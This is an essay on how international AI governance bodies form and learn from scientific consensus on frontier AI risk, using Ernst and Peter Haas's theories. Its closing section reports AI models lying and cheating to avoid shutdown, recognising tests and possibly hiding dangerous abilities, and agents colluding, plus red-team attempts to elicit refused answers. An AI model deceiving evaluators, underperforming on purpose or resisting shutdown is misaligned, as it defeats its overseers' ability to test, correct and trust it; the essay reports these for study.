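# Scientific consensus on frontier AI risks and how international governance bodies learn from it

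## What the international bodies are and what it means for them to learn

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and agents at a given time. In international governance, states try to find out how dangerous these systems are and agree on what developers and governments should do about them, working through shared forums, organisations and networks. Governments held their first summit on the subject only in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, and the first scientific panel on AI mandated by the UN General Assembly began its term in February 2026.

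Three feared harms motivate most of the work. A criminal or a hostile state could use a frontier model to find weaknesses in software and break into banks, hospitals or power grids. Someone could use one for help in making a biological weapon. Humans could also lose the ability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which specialists call loss of control. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in The Indian Express, reports that government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute already probe for misuse by trying to persuade models to answer requests they normally refuse, and have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

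*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for international bodies, even though each country can regulate the developers on its own soil. The first is that AI products, accidents and attacks all cross borders, so national rules may fail to protect even the state that wrote them. The second is that a country hoping for a geopolitical advantage from AI has a reason to regulate too little.

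### Talking, binding and testing

Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international bodies could perform for advanced AI, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance. Their 2023 table named an existing effort for only three: building consensus on opportunities and risks, setting standards, and controlling inputs such as chips. A coarser grouping, by what a body can do with a new finding, is enough to examine how these bodies learn.

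Some bodies can only deliberate. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of states, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The AI summits issue declarations, and 28 countries signed the first one at Bletchley Park.

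The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer AI in the European market, and the Union can fine companies that break them.

A network of government institutes tests models and compares testing methods. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its mission statement (2024) describes its members as technical organisations. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes, as The Indian Express notes, but neither is a member.

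The scientific panels have none of these powers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, writes an annual assessment of what researchers know. The General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution in August 2025. The Dialogue receives the UN Panel's reports (Minkara, 2026), and Fudan University (2026) likewise describes the UN Panel as supplying the evidence and the Dialogue as supplying the policy discussion. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does similar work outside the UN.

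### Adaptation and learning

The political scientist Ernst Haas used "learning" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech, in which an organisation learns whenever it changes for the better. In *When Knowledge Is Power*, Haas (1991) asked why the problem that an international organisation sets out to solve changes over the years. His running example was the World Bank, whose problem was rebuilding Europe in 1945, industrial growth in developing countries by 1955, and eliminating poverty by 1975.

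A bank could take on new tasks in two ways. It could add each task to the last without asking how they fit together or whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Haas calls this adaptation. The bank's activities change, but its underlying beliefs about cause and effect do not. Haas reserves the term "learning" for the second way, in which the bank's members come to doubt their theory of what keeps people poor, adopt another, and reorganize the old tasks to serve a new goal.

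His plainest example of adaptation is the World Health Organization. When new contraceptives appeared, it altered its family-planning programmes without having to ask whether family planning was the right programme. The World Bank of the late 1960s is a better example of learning. It had lent for infrastructure on the theory that growth would trickle down to the poor. Economists came to doubt the theory and claimed to have techniques that reached poor people directly. This changed belief about causes led the bank to change its purpose and finance basic human needs.

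On this account, consensual knowledge makes learning possible. Haas defines it as an understanding of cause and effect, on a matter society cares about, that the interested parties accept and that stays open to challenge. He does not claim that such knowledge is true or complete. It may even begin as an ideology, but unlike an ideology it is continually tested against rival accounts and has to solve problems better than they do. Groups of experts who share a causal model and a policy aim, which Haas calls epistemic communities, bring this knowledge to the officials who make decisions.

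Haas acknowledges that in the World Bank case, the donor countries that dominate the bank accepted the new economics, while the borrowers often opposed it and said it was against their interest. The knowledge was therefore consensual among the countries with the voting power. Any claim that an AI body has learned raises the same question of whose acceptance counted.

A second version of the distinction, between simple and complex learning, comes from the study of nuclear weapons and is associated with Nye's work. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, examined five areas of the superpowers' nuclear relationship, including proliferation and the stability of the arms race, and found different degrees of learning in them. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, associate simple learning with adaptation, in which the means change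 but the overarching goals do not. Complex learning requires people to challenge basic assumptions and re-evaluate the goals themselves.

In South Asia, India's work on missile defence pushed Pakistan towards decoys, multiple warheads and larger missile stocks, which Khan and Jacobs call simple learning at best. The learning would have been complex if the two governments had concluded that each was safer when the other felt secure, and had stopped seeking an advantage. Haas would not call the arms purchases learning at all. His stricter definition suits AI better, because so many governments and organisations have added AI activities since 2023 that a definition covering all of them would not distinguish between them.

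Haas uses "an international organization learns" as shorthand for clusters of officials, in governments and in the organisation's secretariat, agreeing on a new way of seeing the problem. A speech by a head of government is therefore weak evidence of learning, and so is a change of mind by one gifted civil servant. Learning in this sense need not be progress, because the new theory may be cruder than the old one, or wrong.

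Haas thought that international organisations often adapt but rarely truly learn, and that public health came closest to having a record of real breakthroughs. Learning is rare partly because of how these organisations begin. *Learning to Learn* (Haas and Haas, 1995) points out that states asked the early UN bodies to solve problems as they were defined at the founding, and that those problems have since become entangled in ways the founders never imagined.

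Haas speculated that when learning does happen, three conditions tend to coincide: officials stand to gain from solving the problem, usable knowledge exists, and a crisis strikes on an issue that already has attention. Frontier AI plausibly meets the third condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 essay on the OECD's AI site, quotes the interim edition of the Safety Report as describing scientific understanding of general-purpose AI as "very limited", and notes that expert estimates of when AI will reach given levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. Research has progressed since then, but a body cannot reorganise itself around a causal theory on which its advisers do not yet agree.

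Haas offers these types as a way to sort cases. He says they are not a tested theory, and he does not claim that they predict anything. They are useful mainly as a standard that a body is unlikely to meet by accident.

### What people mean by consensus

Calls for a consensus on AI risk conflate at least three kinds of agreement: experts agreeing on a finding, experts agreeing on a remedy, and governments agreeing on a text.

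Researchers can agree on a scientific finding and still disagree about policy. IISD (2026) reports a warning from the UN Panel's first assessment that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI capabilities. Two researchers may both accept it while one wants a licence for every large model and the other wants more money for safety research. Governments can sign a declaration whose wording leaves each of them with its own view of the danger. They can also agree on a text because they have no agreed finding. The UN Panel came about in roughly this way, after an advisory body to the Secretary-General concluded that international discussion of AI lacked a scientifically grounded factual basis and the General Assembly agreed on a resolution to create the Panel.

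Even careful writers often slip from one sense of consensus to another. The essay on the OECD's site describes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as an institution for building "scientific consensus and agreement amongst global decision-makers", but scientific consensus does not guarantee agreement among decision-makers. The same essay makes a more modest and useful suggestion that a consensus "could be as simple as agreeing on what we don't know". That would still be agreement on a finding, and it would help governments see which of their disagreements more research might settle.

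Haas's consensual knowledge falls between the first sense and the third. It begins as an agreement about causes, usually among specialists, but has an effect only once officials treat it as authoritative. The UN Panel's remit covers the early part of this process. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, which on a plain reading leaves governments to choose the remedy.

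### From evidence to revision

Knowledge about frontier AI must go through five steps before an international body can be said to have learned from it. Developers and test institutes produce evidence. Appointed experts judge it in an assessment. The experts, or officials who work with them, turn the assessment into advice for a particular body. The body makes a decision, which may be to do nothing. Later, when results and new evidence come in, it revises that decision or keeps it. Haas described a similar loop, from members' demands through an organisation's programme to its results and back to new demands. He argued that learning, if it occurs at all, occurs in the feedback.

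At each step an outside observer can look for a sign of learning and compare it with what mere adaptation would look like.

| Step | Sign of learning | What adaptation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Institutes change what they test for, because a result undermined a belief about how harm arises | More tests of the same kind, better run |
| Assessment | A new edition withdraws or rewrites a causal claim and gives the reason | New chapters and fresher figures around the same claims |
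| Advice | Officials use the finding to explain the problem, even where it contradicts their government's earlier position | Delegates welcome the report and repeat their old positions |
| Decision | A text or rule changes a goal or a duty and rests the change on the finding | A workshop, fund or working group joins the existing programme |
| Revision | The body alters its own rule because events showed the premise to be wrong | The body moves a deadline or amends a procedure |

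A change counts as a sign that an international body has learned from a scientific finding only if the finding came first and documents connect the two. Otherwise an election, a lobbying campaign or a budget cut may explain the change just as well.

Under Haas's definitions, the network of institutes appears to have adapted rather than learned when it dropped the word "safety" from its name. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government, 2025) attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It cites no new finding about what makes AI dangerous, though the members may have had reasons they did not publish. The network's first guidance document, announced in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026), is also a useful adaptation. It gives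 outside testers guidance on choosing benchmarks, drawing out what a model can do and making results comparable. Better measurement of this kind could later expose a false belief about risk, so adaptation at one step may contribute to learning at another.

Learning can also fail between one step and the next. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute, but Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has yet to settle what happens when the institute's researchers uncover a serious risk. An institute in that position could have excellent evidence that no one acts on. France's institute proposes a partial remedy in a paper that the AI Security Institute summarises. It says that before testing, evaluators should know who will use the results, what that person or office has to decide, and which findings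 would change what they do. If no finding would change what they do, even a sound test cannot lead to learning.

At the UN, the first three steps have now happened once. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report in July 2026, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). He was referring to advice governments have received, which they may not act on. Revision will take the longest to observe. The Global Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, will be its first opportunity to reconsider what it did in its first session (United Nations, 2026).

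## How expert communities change what governments want

The best-known theory of why governments sometimes change their minds in response to expert reports, rather than ignore them, comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) objected that many theories of world politics assume a state knows its own interests and how best to pursue them. When a problem is technical and new, officials often know neither. They cannot decide what their country should want until someone explains how the problem works, and those who explain it gain a good deal of influence over the decision.

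### What the members share

Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, from which they work out what each possible policy would achieve;
- tests of validity, meaning agreed criteria for weighing and accepting evidence in their field;
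- a policy enterprise, meaning a common set of practices aimed at the problem, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

Members of an epistemic community can come from any discipline, and they need not meet formally or work in more than one country. A whole profession does not qualify. Economists, for example, share methods and knowledge but not goals, while a group of Keynesians who work steadily on particular policies may be an epistemic community. Its members agree about both causes and values, which distinguishes it from other groups that try to influence governments.

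| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of agencies |

If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the politics of whaling, Haas counted the cetologists, who study whales, as an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry as an interest group, and the environmentalists as a lobbying coalition.

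Ernst Haas wanted an epistemic community to accept outside tests of its beliefs. His son, Peter Haas, asked only that its members agree among themselves on criteria for validity, because he doubted that outsiders could identify or evaluate the experts' claims. Peter Haas's theory is about experts' political influence, and he did not assume that they are right, because a community can agree on something false.

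### When governments turn to experts

The theory applies under a strict form of uncertainty, in which decision makers lack adequate information about their situation or the general knowledge to predict what each course of action would do. They may be able to list the possible outcomes, but they cannot assign probabilities to them. Frontier AI fits this description well.

Uncertainty gives experts a chance to influence policy partly because it disrupts ordinary politics. Leaders cannot easily tell which allies they need or which position will help them stay in office, and a ministry's standard procedures may stop working. But officials do not always notice how little they understand. Peter Haas thought that they often seek help only after a crisis, and that experts sometimes cause the crisis by publishing an alarming result.

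Once officials are listening, experts can frame the issue by defining what kind of problem it is. They can help a government work out its own interests by telling it who would gain and lose from a ban. They can also rule out some options as unworkable and influence how ministers choose among the rest. Experts have the most lasting influence when they take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they keep shaping policy after the crisis has passed and write rules and standards that stay in force after they leave.

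Early rules matter because officials reuse them. When Norway had to regulate offshore oil rigs in the 1970s, its oil ministry reused the safety regulations it had applied to oil tankers. Haas therefore expected experts to have even more influence when governments regulate a field for the first time and have no strong views about it.

### The Mediterranean

Peter Haas had already applied the idea to efforts to clean up the Mediterranean in *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989). In the early 1970s the coastal governments knew the sea was dirty, but few knew what was polluting it, and many officials thought mainly of oil from tankers. Several of the governments were also enemies. Algeria and other developing countries suspected that pollution rules would hold back their industry.

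The experts were ecologists and marine scientists from the region, together with like-minded officials at the UN Environment Programme, which organised the negotiations. They regarded the sea as a single ecosystem and believed that much of its pollution came from land, through sewers, factories, farms and rivers. If they were right, a treaty on pollution from ships would leave most of the problem unaddressed. The UN programme supported monitoring in laboratories around the coast, which gave other marine scientists a reason to join. Haas later noted that these allies shared some of the ecologists' causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not their whole outlook.

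Governments adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975. Their first two protocols, in 1976, covered dumping from ships and aircraft and emergencies such as oil spills, which roughly matched how officials had seen the problem. Meanwhile, ecologists advised governments, and some took posts in national environment agencies. In 1980 the governments signed a protocol on pollution from land, which brought their own factories and sewage under international rules. Algeria and Egypt were not early enthusiasts, but they came to support the plan as ecologists gained influence in their administrations.

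This looks like learning in Ernst Haas's sense, since the new duty followed from a new belief about causes. The evidence that the experts brought it about comes mostly from comparing countries. Governments in which the ecologists had gained a foothold supported stronger controls than those in which they had not. This is reasonable evidence, but a government that already cared about pollution may also have been quicker to hire ecologists, which would produce some of the same pattern. Peter Haas also considered whether the outcome simply reflected the wishes of France, the strongest economy on the coast, but argued that French power could not explain why the rules kept widening.

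The case is weaker evidence about whether the water became cleaner. Officials tend to choose measures that their ministries can administer, and these may not be enough to protect the sea.

### Nuclear arms control

Adler (1992) studied a case with higher stakes and far less trust between the governments, which makes it the better comparison for frontier AI. A group of American strategists and scientists, including the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner, came to reject the view, which seemed obvious in the 1950s, that a country should defend its cities against missiles if it could.

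Cold War arms control experts reasoned that neither superpower would strike first as long as each was sure the other could retaliate. A missile shield would weaken that assurance. The side without one would fear that its opponent could attack, destroy most of its missiles on the ground and then shoot down the few it fired back. It would respond by building more missiles, or by firing early in a crisis. Both superpowers therefore had an interest in leaving their cities undefended against missiles, despite their rivalry.

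People who held this view entered government with President Kennedy in 1961. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that year. Morton Halperin, who had written *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling, later held a senior post at the Pentagon. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile-defence sites.

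In Adler's account, the American government selected the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the treaty regime developed from them. He compares the process to evolution: politicians select an idea, institutions retain it, and it spreads at home and then abroad. The Soviet Union had its own expert community, so both political systems had to accept the idea.

Soviet leaders also had ordinary reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the United States was ahead in the technology. Because self-interest and shared theory both favoured a treaty, the experts' ideas probably explain its form better than they explain why both governments wanted one. The ideas also did not prevail permanently. The United States withdrew in 2002, under an administration that wanted missile defences and regarded the treaty as a relic of the Cold War.

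Adler also found that the arms control community was made up of several factions with common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. An epistemic community evidently does not have to be very united to change policy. But the factions shared a specific causal argument, and negotiators learned from it what to limit.

### Objections to the theory

A sceptic can accept both accounts and still argue that governments chose the experts who suited them. Peter Haas conceded much of this. Decision makers sometimes want advice only to justify a policy they have already chosen, and they can blame the advisers if it fails. They may also cite the data as a reason to wait. But Haas argued that governments cannot fully control the experts they bring in, so a community recruited for political cover may still move policy towards goals the officials never had in mind. The Mediterranean case supports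 his argument, because governments that set out to deal with oil spills ended up regulating their own factories. The arms control case supports the sceptic rather more, since the American government picked one group's ideas over those of rival groups.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) is generally hopeful about scientists talking across borders, but warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe "independent" expertise and that some scientists bring their own political biases.

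Political power also limits experts' influence on governments. In the 1992 special issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concluded from this case that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. He also accepted that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far they follow expert networks. By that standard, frontier AI is an unfavourable case, because governments see it as a source of economic and military strength. Even when experts persuade governments, the governments may not cooperate. For international commodity agreements, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and attempts at coordination collapsed.

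Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, challenges a basic assumption of the theory of epistemic communities, that experts establish the facts first and take them to politicians afterwards. In *States of Knowledge* (2004) and elsewhere, she argues that societies make their knowledge and their political order together, a process she calls co-production. Political institutions influence which questions get research money, who counts as an expert and how much proof is enough. The resulting knowledge strengthens the institutions that asked for it.

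Co-production would help explain why states often react differently to the same expert evidence, a fact that troubled Peter Haas. He cites research on how American and British regulators judged the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, and on how Canada and the United States regulated the weedkiller alachlor. Something similar could happen with AI. A government worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons might found an institute to test for them. The institute would then produce evidence about those risks, while there would be less evidence about harms that no institute tests for.

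Haas accepted that society influences what experts believe, but denied that it influences all of them in the same way or permanently. His best example is a group of atmospheric scientists employed by industry, who kept to their scientific beliefs about the ozone layer even though these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. The example shows that experts can resist an employer, but it does not address Jasanoff's point about which questions anyone was studying in the first place, on which she seems to be right.

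Daniel Sarewitz doubts that more science settles political disputes. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that nature is complex enough for different disciplines to produce different but equally sound bodies of fact. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, a plant geneticist looks at breeders' control over a gene, while an ecologist looks at what the plant may do once planted in a field. Each side in a conflict over values can find sound research that supports it, and further research gives both sides more support. Sarewitz proposes that people argue openly about values first, then use science to pursue the goal they choose.

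His argument is strongest where people want different things. It is weaker for nuclear war and marine pollution, because neither superpower wanted a war and no coastal government wanted a dead sea, so a better understanding of cause and effect could help everyone. Even Peter Haas agreed that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, governments tend to settle the issue on political more than technical grounds.

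In *When does power listen to truth?* (2004), Peter Haas set stricter conditions than he had before for experts to influence governments. He argued that experts should develop their consensus at a distance from political control, and that it should then be brought to politicians by people they trust, in a usable form. To be usable, knowledge must be credible, legitimate and relevant to a decision that someone faces. On this view, experts who still disagree with each other, or who form their views under government supervision, are much less likely to change what a government wants.

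It is hard to say how often the theory holds. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that the idea had developed little since the 1992 volume, and that most research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers who study one influential group at a time will learn how influence works, but much less about the groups that governments ignored.

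### Is there an epistemic community for frontier AI?

Ahmed and co-authors argue that overlapping groups have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". Its members draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. They also draw on the study of existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

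The study is descriptive. Ahmed and co-authors asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the community going, and they looked for the answer at four sites:

- online community building, through web forums and career advice;
- AI forecasting;
- AI safety research;
- prize competitions.

A person's friends, job and sources of information can all come from the community concerned with AI risk. For example, an imaginary student joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and the debates on the community's forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends her free time reading safety papers that members post on the same forums. Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The community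 survived the loss of this funding when his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

Ahmed and co-authors give good evidence that an AI safety community exists, but weaker evidence that it meets Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They define such a community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which leaves out Haas's requirements that members agree about causes and share a policy enterprise. They also chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so their work cannot establish whether AI safety researchers are more united than the people who disagree with them.

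Two of those other groups are also influential. Researchers in the field usually called AI ethics put present harms first. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, criticised large language models for their environmental impact, for absorbing prejudice from their training text and for producing fluent writing that misleads readers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take another position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to spread through the economy over decades, with people and institutions remaining in control.

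Researchers who study AI risks all value preventing harm, but they disagree about whose harm is most urgent. A longtermist may give priority to a small chance of extinction because so many future lives depend on it. An AI ethics researcher is more likely to start with a person whom a faulty system has already denied a loan or a job. Members of each group mostly agree with one another on this point, though agreement among AI safety researchers has limits because some, such as Yoshua Bengio, came to the subject from mainstream machine learning rather than effective altruism.

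Experts who advise an international body also have to serve governments with different values. According to Chatham House, the approaches of Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union stem from rights and democratic values, while China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security.

Experts hold different causal beliefs about the dangers of AI. AI safety researchers tend to attribute the danger to the model itself, since a sufficiently capable system might pursue goals that nobody intended or give criminals skills they lacked. AI ethics researchers attribute it to the companies that collect the data and deploy the product. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends mostly on the setting in which people use a system, and they deny that capability alone amounts to power over the world.

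People who hold these different theories favour different actions even when they agree that a harm is real. Suppose criminals use a language model to write convincing fraudulent emails. Someone who thinks the model is the source of the danger will want the developer to train it to refuse such requests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model often cannot distinguish a fraudulent email from an ordinary business one, and would rather improve email defences. More evidence of email fraud would not settle this disagreement, because both sides already expect it.

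Frontier AI experts fall furthest short on the criterion of shared tests of validity. Members of the AI safety community take forecasts, forum arguments and experiments on models seriously as evidence about systems that do not exist yet. AI ethics researchers rely more on audits and documented cases of harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the history of how earlier technologies spread. A result that would persuade one group may therefore not persuade another.

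*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025), says there is still no scientific consensus on what AI is or what impact it can have. It also describes the first phase of a science in Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change, in which researchers have many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. Research on frontier AI risk looks much like this phase.

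Peter Haas judges experts' claims by the expert community's own standards, while Ernst Haas requires a test that outsiders can apply. Some AI safety methods would satisfy both, because an outsider can check a dated forecast once the date has passed, or rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer. An argument that a future system would permanently escape human control may persuade everyone on a forum and so pass Peter Haas's test, but Ernst Haas's test is harder to pass because nobody can yet check the claim in full.

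In 2024 Chatham House found no global consensus on benchmarks for AI safety. The guidance that the network of government institutes announced in July 2026 is progress towards common tests of what a model can do. But it does not explain how to estimate the likelihood of real-world harm from a test score, which is what researchers mostly disagree about.

**Policy enterprise.** AI safety researchers widely agree on testing models for dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the results. They disagree about nearly everything else, and some build frontier models while others want development to stop. AI ethics researchers generally prefer legal duties and accountability for the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands because they think this concentrates power and creates its own weak points.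 People from all three groups can support measures that produce information, such as transparency rules and incident reporting, for their own reasons.

AI safety researchers by themselves therefore come close to being an epistemic community. They share many values and practices, and the arms control case suggests that a few internal factions would not disqualify them. But they lack a specific causal claim that negotiators could use to decide what to limit, like the argument about missile shields. In Peter Haas's table, they fall somewhere between an epistemic community and a social movement. His question about withdrawal would help to place them. It is unclear what evidence would lead most of them to leave the policy debate, though one could ask the same of their critics.

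Frontier AI experts belong to several rival groups that sometimes form a coalition. These groups can support the same transparency rule or sign the same report, but they don't share tests of validity that would let one group change another's mind. If a panel appoints members from each group, those members still have to agree on what would count as evidence.

Some AI safety experts have taken government posts before their field has reached consensus. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Ahmed and co-authors describe members of the community working across industry, universities and policy organisations. Mediterranean ecologists also gained influence through government jobs, but Peter Haas recommended in 2004 that experts reach consensus first. Without consensus, a government that dislikes one group's advice can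 find well-qualified people in another group who will advise something different.

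## How a shared assessment of AI risk is made

The expert panels that assess frontier AI for governments collect and judge existing research, then report what they think it supports. They do not run experiments themselves, so their conclusions depend first on what evidence people outside AI companies can see, and then on who drafts the text, who comments on it and who can change it.

### Evidence that developers hold

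Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the *Preliminary Report* that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released on 1 July 2026. A company that trains a frontier model can run it before anyone else, examine its internal workings, switch off its safeguards and watch how customers use it. Outsiders usually get only the finished product and what the company chooses to publish.

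The UN Panel lists six problems in assessing such a model. One is that developers know far more about it than anyone else does. The other five concern the tests, and most of those five would remain even if developers shared everything they have.

Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Makers of medicines and aircraft face rigorous outside checks. The Panel concludes that without similar checks for AI, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Even without lying, a company could mislead the public by running ten tests and publishing eight, or by reporting that a model failed at a dangerous task without explaining how hard its staff tried to make it succeed.

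One problem with testing AI models is that the answers may have been in a model's training data. Its score then reflects memory and is a poor guide to how it would handle similar questions. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, but then outside readers cannot inspect them. Another problem is that many tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models answered 36% correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%. When every leading model scores near the top, the test can no longer show which is most capable.

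The next two problems have no close parallel in exams. Some models deceive, which the Panel defines as systematically misleading people or other agents about what the system knows, plans or can do. In the laboratory, models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that can do both might hide a dangerous ability during a test, whether or not a person told it to.

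Evaluation awareness has already undermined at least one assessment. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from a May 2026 conference, describes the case (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend.

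The sixth problem comes from AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent's abilities depend on its tools and surroundings as well as on the model, so the UN Panel wants testers to examine the whole system as people will use it. Several agents may also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and testing one agent alone cannot reveal this. The Singapore Consensus asks testers to record the system version, the task, the environment and the methods they used to draw out an ability, because any of these can change the result.

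These errors bias test results in different directions. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance makes it look less dangerous. An expert reading a published score often cannot tell which error, if either, has affected it.

The UN Panel sees three ways to improve the evidence, each with its own difficulty. The first is to test models on real work in realistic environments. These tests stay challenging for longer as models improve, but they cost more to build than a quiz. The second is to look for hidden behaviour inside a model, for example by training another program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Outside researchers can do this with a company's closed model only if the company grants them deeper access. The third is for developers to monitor their systems after release, but they have no common standard for doing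 so while protecting users' privacy, and they cannot see how people use downloaded models.

### What outsiders can check

Government institutes see more of AI systems than most outsiders do. In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and then OpenAI's o1. The companies took part voluntarily, and when access is voluntary, the developer has a say in how long the testers get and how much of the system they can examine.

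The institutes' international network has also run joint tests, in which members examine the same model and compare results. In the first, presented at the network's launch, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and learned that small differences in method could affect their results. Meta had already published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power could have run it, and the exercise gave the institutes no access to a closed model.

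Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. It sent its first requests in August 2026. These requests should reduce developers' control over what regulators know. They will help expert panels much less, because officials must protect trade secrets and the panels have no automatic right to the answers.

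The UN Panel has no such power of its own. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Safety Report began under a similar limit. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted that its interim edition relied solely on published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary data. They suggested that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the government institutes, could collect test results and usage data from companies. These intermediaries would remove or combine the sensitive parts before passing the data to scientists, but the UN resolution did not create any such intermediary.

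A panel that can use only published material will rely heavily on what developers publish. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the UN Panel warns about developers assessing themselves but bases its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They also object that the Panel does not explain how it corrects for this.

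The objection is partly fair. The Panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months draws on work by METR, a non-profit that tests agents. Neither organisation builds frontier models, so this is better than a company evaluating its own models. But both can measure only what developers let them use, and the Panel could have noted this limit beside the figures.

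### Three assessments, from mandate to final text

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel its mandate, and the Panel may add thematic briefs to its annual report when it thinks them necessary. Participants at a conference convened by the government of Singapore produced the Singapore Consensus, without a mandate from a group of states.

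The three differ in scope. The 2026 Safety Report covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Partly to complement the UN Panel's work, it leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The UN Panel has to assess opportunities and impacts as well as risks, and its report covers topics from crop forecasting to children's rights. The Singapore Consensus covers technical safety research but not policy research.

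The UN Panel is not allowed to assess military uses of AI. It interprets this rule as excluding even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that the military domain is involved. It can therefore consider a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen, but apparently not a state that uses a model in a weapons programme.

All three groups say they do not aim to tell governments what to do. The UN Panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Under this rule, a panel may report that few outsiders test frontier models and explain what such tests could find, but it should not tell governments to require such tests.

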